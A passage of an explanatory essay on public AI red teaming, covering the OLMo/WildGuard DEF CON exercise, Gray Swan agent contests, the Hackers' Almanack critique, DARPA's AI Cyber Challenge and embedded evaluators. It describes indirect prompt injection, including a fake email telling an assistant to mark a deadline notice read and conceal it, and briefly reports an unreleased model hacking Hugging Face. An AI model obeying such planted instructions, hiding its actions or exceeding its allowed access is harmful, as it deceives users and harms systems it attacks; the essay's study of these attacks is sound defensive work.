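The report deserved its prize because it identified a kind of use for which the model was unfit. The discovery itself was less impressive. McGregor and colleagues say that other OLMo documentation, which participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice. Legal misinformation had also been a challenge the year before, and the organizers had written a card with few details and some claims that no model could meet, so that there would be plenty to find. Shea-Blymyer's main achievement was producing evidence that the maker's representatives accepted and getting them to act on it within two days.

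### What changed in OLMo

They changed only the documentation. McGregor and colleagues expect the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but that is not a record of a fix. They also argue that the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistakes of lawyers who filed invented cases in court. This seems optimistic, because a lawyer careful enough to read a model card before asking about a statute would probably have looked up the statute anyway.

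The panel did find one problem that somebody could have fixed directly. When WildGuard detected a harmful request at the event, it passed the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, rather than blocking the answer. OLMo did not always follow those instructions. This safeguard was looser than the panel had expected, and many of the reports partly reflected it. It would explain some of the jailbreaks, but not the imaginary law.

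The exercise tested the reporting process more thoroughly than the model. It showed that outsiders and a model's maker can agree on what counts as evidence, even when some of the outsiders have never written a statistical report. But conditions were unusually favorable. OLMo is one of the most open language models, its makers had volunteered, and participants could argue with the panel in person.

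CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the judges working nonstop all weekend on 200 reports. A company with a popular commercial product would have more reports and less time for each. The judges called on legal experts for some reports, and on the second day they required submissions in English because they had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. The English requirement saved time but made it harder to report flaws that are more common in other languages. In 2023 Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student from MIT, had found that models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English.

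Cattell concluded from the two exercises that public red teaming of a model is not yet possible, because the documentation and the tests behind it are too poor.

### Public red teaming since then

The AI Village planned a third exercise for August 2025, in which participants would look for errors and gaps in the evaluations, the sets of questions and automatic checks that makers use to produce the figures on a model card. In 2024 the organizers had assumed that the evaluations were sound, then found that faulty ones could give false assurance. The village's notice for DEF CON 33 opened with "AI red teaming is broken". The village's program page lists no results, and in 2026 it still listed the exercise as running online "in about a month". For DEF CON in August 2026, AI Village's *Events* lists demonstrations, a capture-the-flag contest and posters about attacks on AI agents, but no new edition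 of the exercise.

Others have adopted the format. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), Humane Intelligence and a Singapore government agency ran a challenge in November 2024 on harmful content specific to the region's languages and cultures, because earlier efforts had mostly been Western.

The largest contests since then have taken place online, on a platform run by the AI security company Gray Swan. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, acting as agents with simulated tools, to break their rules. Sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies put up $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts, about 3 percent, succeeded, and that every model failed at least once on every type of behavior tested. Attackers succeeded 27.1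 percent of the time when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a document or web page, compared with 5.7 percent when they wrote to it directly.

A later contest focused on hidden instructions. In one scenario, a user asks an AI assistant to check for urgent email, and a fake marketing message tells the assistant to mark an important deadline notice as read. The attack succeeded only if the assistant also didn't mention this in its reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

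These contests avoid some of the problems of 2023. The published results name the models, so a customer can compare them. In most scenarios of the later contest, software could check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, which is easier than deciding what a chatbot meant about doctors. The success rates still do not show how often real attacks would work, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues say that real attackers would usually know less.

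The contests also produce attacks that can be used in further testing. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says that attacks that worked on more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A developer can therefore learn something from attacks on a competitor's more robust model, if it can obtain them.

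In 2024 the AI Village promised to publish every report, appeal and answer straight after the event. Gray Swan makes less public. It gives each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gives the full data to the British and American government institutes. From the later contest it has published only 95 successful attacks, all of which worked against Alibaba's Qwen and none against a closed model. This conflicts with Moss's view that hackers' knowledge should be free to all, but a lab may have no quick way to stop a published attack.

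## The case that red teaming is not enough

In early February 2025, six months after the second exercise, DEF CON Franklin published its first Hackers' Almanack. The opening chapter was titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". According to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025), governments worldwide were calling on AI companies to use red teaming, and heads of state and AI executives met in Paris the following week to discuss AI safety.

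DEF CON Franklin takes its name from Benjamin Franklin, who published *Poor Richard's Almanack*. The project's co-founder Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, runs the University of Chicago's Cyber Policy Initiative. The project translates hackers' findings for policymakers and sends hackers to help water utilities that are short of money and staff. By the time its own first Almanack came out, it had recruited 331 volunteers and was working with six water systems in four states.

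Sven Cattell of the AI Village signed the chapter's main argument. The heading and the policy recommendations are unsigned, and Moss signed only the epilogue. The acknowledgments thank Braun, Moss, Adam Shostack and two others. Shostack was probably the editor, since he wrote in *The DEF CON 33 Hackers Almanack* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026) that he had "again served as editor" for the next edition.

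### Cattell's argument

Cattell, who had run both public exercises, thinks attacking models is worth doing but that governments are asking for the wrong thing. Evaluations check for known problems, while red teaming is supposed to look for problems nobody has thought of. When governments demand red teaming before a model's release, companies in practice run a set of evaluations and report the results, so the requirement may only produce more checks for problems they already knew about.

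Those checks cannot cover everything, because people can type anything into a language model. Cattell says that even the largest companies cannot afford test data for every use and every restriction. A small team at Microsoft, Stanford or a government agency will always miss something.

Outsiders could fill the gaps, but they would need to know what the model is for. If a chatbot writes a convincing ransom note, that is a failure in a homework helper for children, but it may be what a crime novelist wanted. If the documentation doesn't specify the model's intended users, a tester who gets such a note can't show that anything is wrong.

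Cattell would therefore start with the uses and restrictions a maker wants for its model, rather than with a list of possible harms. Makers would agree on standard formats for evaluations. They would then run disclosure programs like those in software, but outsiders could report faults in the evaluations as well as in the model. If a toxicity test missed insults in slang, for example, someone could report it, and the maker would have to correct both the test and the published score. Cattell says participants in 2024 wrote better tests for some security topics than the existing ones, and that hackers paid with bounties "can do an amazing job at this". His proposal amounts to better-organized public red teaming, which is much milder than the heading above it.

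Shostack doubts the value of warning AI companies privately, which seems to undercut this, but a disclosure program doesn't have to keep reports secret. A company could accept reports, pay for them and let the finders publish immediately.

The unsigned text makes a broader claim, that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". The two exercises support it, since neither led to a documented repair of a model. But the claim is too strong in general. Ordinary software isn't secure by this standard either, even after decades of hacking. In the later contest on hidden instructions, attackers succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, so some makers have evidently learned to make their models harder to fool. It is hard to tell from outside how much red teaming contributed to this.

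### Secure by design

The policy recommendations go further than Cattell does and call for companies to move beyond "penetrate and patch" and make AI secure by design, which means building a product so that whole classes of flaw cannot arise. CISA was leading an international coalition for this approach in ordinary software. DEF CON Franklin compares the shift to secure design to the history of car safety, in which people blamed crashes on "the nut behind the wheel" until they accepted that nobody could drive certain cars safely.

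Another chapter of the same Almanack shows why design matters. Bill Demirkapi, an independent researcher, searched huge collections of internet records and found more than 66,000 abandoned website domains that attackers could take over to impersonate real businesses. Security people had known about the problem since 2015. A company can clean up its own domains, but others will keep making the same mistake until cloud providers change the design that allows it.

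Cattell and the policy text both offer medical device regulation as a model for AI, but they differ on how much it requires before a device goes on sale. Cattell says the law asks for vague "best efforts" before sale and has detailed requirements for handling flaw reports afterwards. He likes this arrangement and would leave the details of red teaming to the vendor. The policy text instead cites the Food and Drug Administration's 48 pages of guidance on cybersecurity, much of it about design before sale. Most of the work would therefore fall after release under Cattell's plan and before release under the other. The hacker v3ga complained that the agency accepted devices despite his reports of critical flaws, which suggests that somebody still needs to act on reports even when there is guidance on design.

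The policy text also says companies should improve the underlying models, not only the products built around them. It suggests that AI companies prefer to talk about whole products because they want to keep their training methods secret. But it doesn't explain how to design a model that resists manipulation. It calls for the AI and security communities to develop methods of analysis together, so there is still no known way to achieve the goal of making AI "secure by design".

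### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Almanack is much more enthusiastic about the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA announced at Black Hat in August 2023 with Moss on stage. The challenge was to use AI to secure ordinary software, which does not make the AI itself more secure.

DARPA was concerned about the old code inside critical infrastructure. Kathleen Fisher, explaining the agency's thinking at DEF CON in 2024, cited a survey in which 96 percent of industrial codebases contained open-source software and 84 percent contained at least one known vulnerability. There are not enough people to fix all of this code by hand.

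The teams' systems had to find and patch the organizers' planted flaws alone: Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. Consider a common kind of flaw in programs written in the language C. The program sets aside room for a name of 64 characters but never checks the length. A longer name spills into the neighboring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to take control of the computer. A competing system would deal with it roughly as follows:

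1. It looks for the flaw. Conventional tools analyze the code or run it on large numbers of strange inputs, and a language model helps decide where to look and what to try.
2. It proves that the flaw is real by producing an input, such as a name of 5,000 characters, that makes the program crash.
3. It writes a patch, such as a check on the length of the name, and tests whether the crash has stopped and the program still works.
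4. It submits the proof and the patch together. The scoring rewarded speed and accuracy.

The AI can clearly tell from the crash whether it has succeeded. The judges in 2023 had no comparable signal when deciding whether a chatbot had insulted non-doctors.

DARPA (2024) reported the semifinal results after DEF CON 32, and the final took place a year later at DEF CON 33:

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
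|---|---|---|
| Software repositories | 5 | 28 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The one real flaw in the semifinal was the SQLite zero-day. DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws in the final, so early press reports give lower rates of 77 percent for finding flaws and 61 percent for patching them. The corrected version, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), still understates the systems' patching rate. It reports that they patched 68 percent of the flaws they identified, but they patched 43 of 54, or 80 percent.

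Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. DARPA advertises a cost of about $152 per task and compares it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. That comparison is too flattering because a successful task could be a proof, a patch or an assessment of somebody else's bug report, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. Some of that paid for several teams to find the same flaw, so a single system might do it for less. Neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes the two years of development, for which DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes.

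The real flaws are a better test than the planted ones because nobody had put them there to be found. CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java programs and none of the six in C programs, although they had done about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. Six is a small sample, and the software's maintainers had found and patched one of those flaws at the same time. Still, much of the old code that worried DARPA is written in C.

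To accept their prizes, the teams had to publish their systems for anyone to use. This helps defenders who could not afford such a tool, but an attacker can use the same software and stop after step two.

### TRACTOR

Another DARPA project would make the search for many of these flaws unnecessary. TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, aims to use language models and program analysis to translate old C code into Rust, a newer, memory-safe language. When a name is too long in ordinary Rust code, the program stops instead of writing the excess into neighboring memory, so nobody has to find each place where a programmer forgot to check the length.

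The translation would not remove every kind of flaw. The insurer's website that displayed social security numbers would still display them if it were written in Rust. Developers would also have to be willing to maintain their programs in a language they may not know. But the Almanack expects a dramatic improvement if the project works. It sees the AI Cyber Challenge as faster red teaming of software, whereas TRACTOR would leave fewer flaws for a red team to find. It then asks, "Where is the TRACTOR of AI?"

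The Almanack doesn't answer this question. A translator can aim for memory safety because it has an exact definition that a computer can check, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a chatbot that never helps a criminal.

The nearest thing AI has to secure design is probably limiting what a system can do. In the contest scenario where a marketing email told an assistant to mark a deadline notice as read, the attack would fail against any assistant that can read mail but not change it, even though the model would be as easy to fool as before. Such limits make the assistant less useful, and they don't help when the harm lies in the answer itself, as with invented laws. They also change the product around the model, and the Almanack suggests that companies may emphasize this kind of improvement for their own convenience. Companies may well do so, but these limits are something definite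 that secure design for AI can currently offer.

### The second Almanack

In a May 2026 interview, Forcepoint's *Bridging Hackers and Government*, Braun said the headline first planned for the second Almanack's AI chapter was that AI red teaming was "still bullshit" but AI was now winning hacking competitions. He said "Jeff", evidently Moss, found this too confusing, so they chose something simpler. This secondhand account is one of the few pieces of evidence about Moss's part in the argument. Moss seems to have objected to the wording, and Braun mentions no objection to the claim.

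The Almanack, published in February 2026, gave more attention to AI as an attacker. Speakers at DEF CON 33 had shown AI agents finding zero-days, poisoning libraries of machine learning software and cloning the voices of air traffic controllers. Braun's favorite example was a man who entered an AI in a capture-the-flag contest and let it run by itself. It finished in the top 10 percent even though he started it late.

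The Almanack describes global standards for AI red teaming as "largely performative" and calls for trusted, non-governmental standards bodies to step in because industry has not. The announcement from University of Chicago Harris gives no example of a performative standard, so the charge is hard to check. Braun gives a more useful explanation. He says nobody has defined what a red team is supposed to attack. It could be the app on a phone, the data center, the model and its weights, or the training data. Breaking into a data center and talking a chatbot into insulting people can both be called red teaming the AI, but they test entirely different defenses.

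Braun wants industry, government, academics and hackers to write a list of security controls together. He would prefer something like the 18 controls published by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security to the more complicated framework of NIST, the US standards agency. He would leave enforcement to the courts. If a company ignored the list and someone was harmed as a result, the victim could sue, and a judge could use the list to help decide whether the company had taken due care. The government would help write the list, but a non-governmental body could still be in charge of it, as the Almanack proposes.

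The plan's advantage is that it would not have to wait for legislators to write detailed rules. But lawsuits come after the damage, take years, and require a victim who can show what went wrong. The list would also need controls that work, and Braun himself doubts that the companies have "any idea how to secure any of this stuff". A list written today could include many controls for locking up data centers and restricting access to weights, which are familiar security problems, but far fewer for making a model behave.

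Jessica Ji and Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET made a similar complaint about red teaming at DEF CON 34 in August 2026. Shea-Blymyer had won the prize for the best report two years earlier. Their *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* says that the practice lacks scientific grounding, that testers work inconsistently, and that their reports vary too much to be fully useful to others. Ji and Shea-Blymyer carried out an interview study to make the reports more systematic. This response is less dramatic than the Almanack's and could begin without a new institution.

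### Whether finding leads to fixing

Since the AI Cyber Challenge final, AI has become so good at finding software flaws that people may not be able to fix them fast enough. S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026) describes fears that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, would lead to the disclosure of more flaws than anyone could fix.

In the survey that Fisher cited in 2024, 74 percent of the codebases contained high-risk flaws that were already known but had not been fixed. Finding flaws faster could add to this backlog. If maintainers have time to repair only 50 flaws a month, they will still repair 50 when a better AI reports 2,000 a month instead of 1,000.

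SQLite's developers fixed their zero-day in about a week, but they had only one report and were ready to act on it. Often the people who could act are waiting for each other. The first Almanack describes a standard that internet providers use to manage customers' modems remotely. Vendors don't want to pay to replace the insecure code until providers demand it, and providers don't want to update until every modem already in use is ready. As a result, the insecure code stays in use, however many hackers point out the problem.

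AI can write both reports and patches, and the 11 patches for real flaws in DARPA's final are a start. But someone who knows the program still has to check each patch before millions of people install it, so the shortage shifts from people who can find flaws to people who can review patches. SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026) concludes that security teams must move from patching toward building safer software.

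This is the strongest practical support for the Almanack's position, though it comes from software and not from AI models. It means that the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer anyone has become, and that money for another search might do more good if spent on maintainers' time or on projects like TRACTOR. Defenders should still look for flaws, since attackers can look for the same ones with similar tools.

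### Who should do the testing

Cattell wants to let many outsiders report flaws. Another approach is for a company to let in a few outside experts, called embedded evaluators, and show them much more than the public sees. They can start before a model is released, as the AI safety organization Apollo Research has done with OpenAI models.

For the most serious dangers, embedded evaluators have a clear advantage. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so no visitor to DEF CON could have tested it. An evaluator inside the company has a chance to examine such a model and its safeguards before something goes wrong. But the evaluator is there only because the company agreed. A bank, by contrast, doesn't choose its examiners, who have a regulator's power behind them.

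A handful of experts will also not think of every use, which is the weakness Cattell described. No company would have picked Dustin Farley, who had to ask what a model card was, yet nobody earned more at the 2024 exercise. Open programs remain the better way to find out how a released model fails people who speak other languages or use it for work its makers never considered.

The companies could pay for both embedded evaluators and outside reports. Accepting the evaluators as a replacement for the reports would be a mistake, since the company decides whom to admit. A public standard like the one Braun wants would make it easier to see what an evaluator could not examine.
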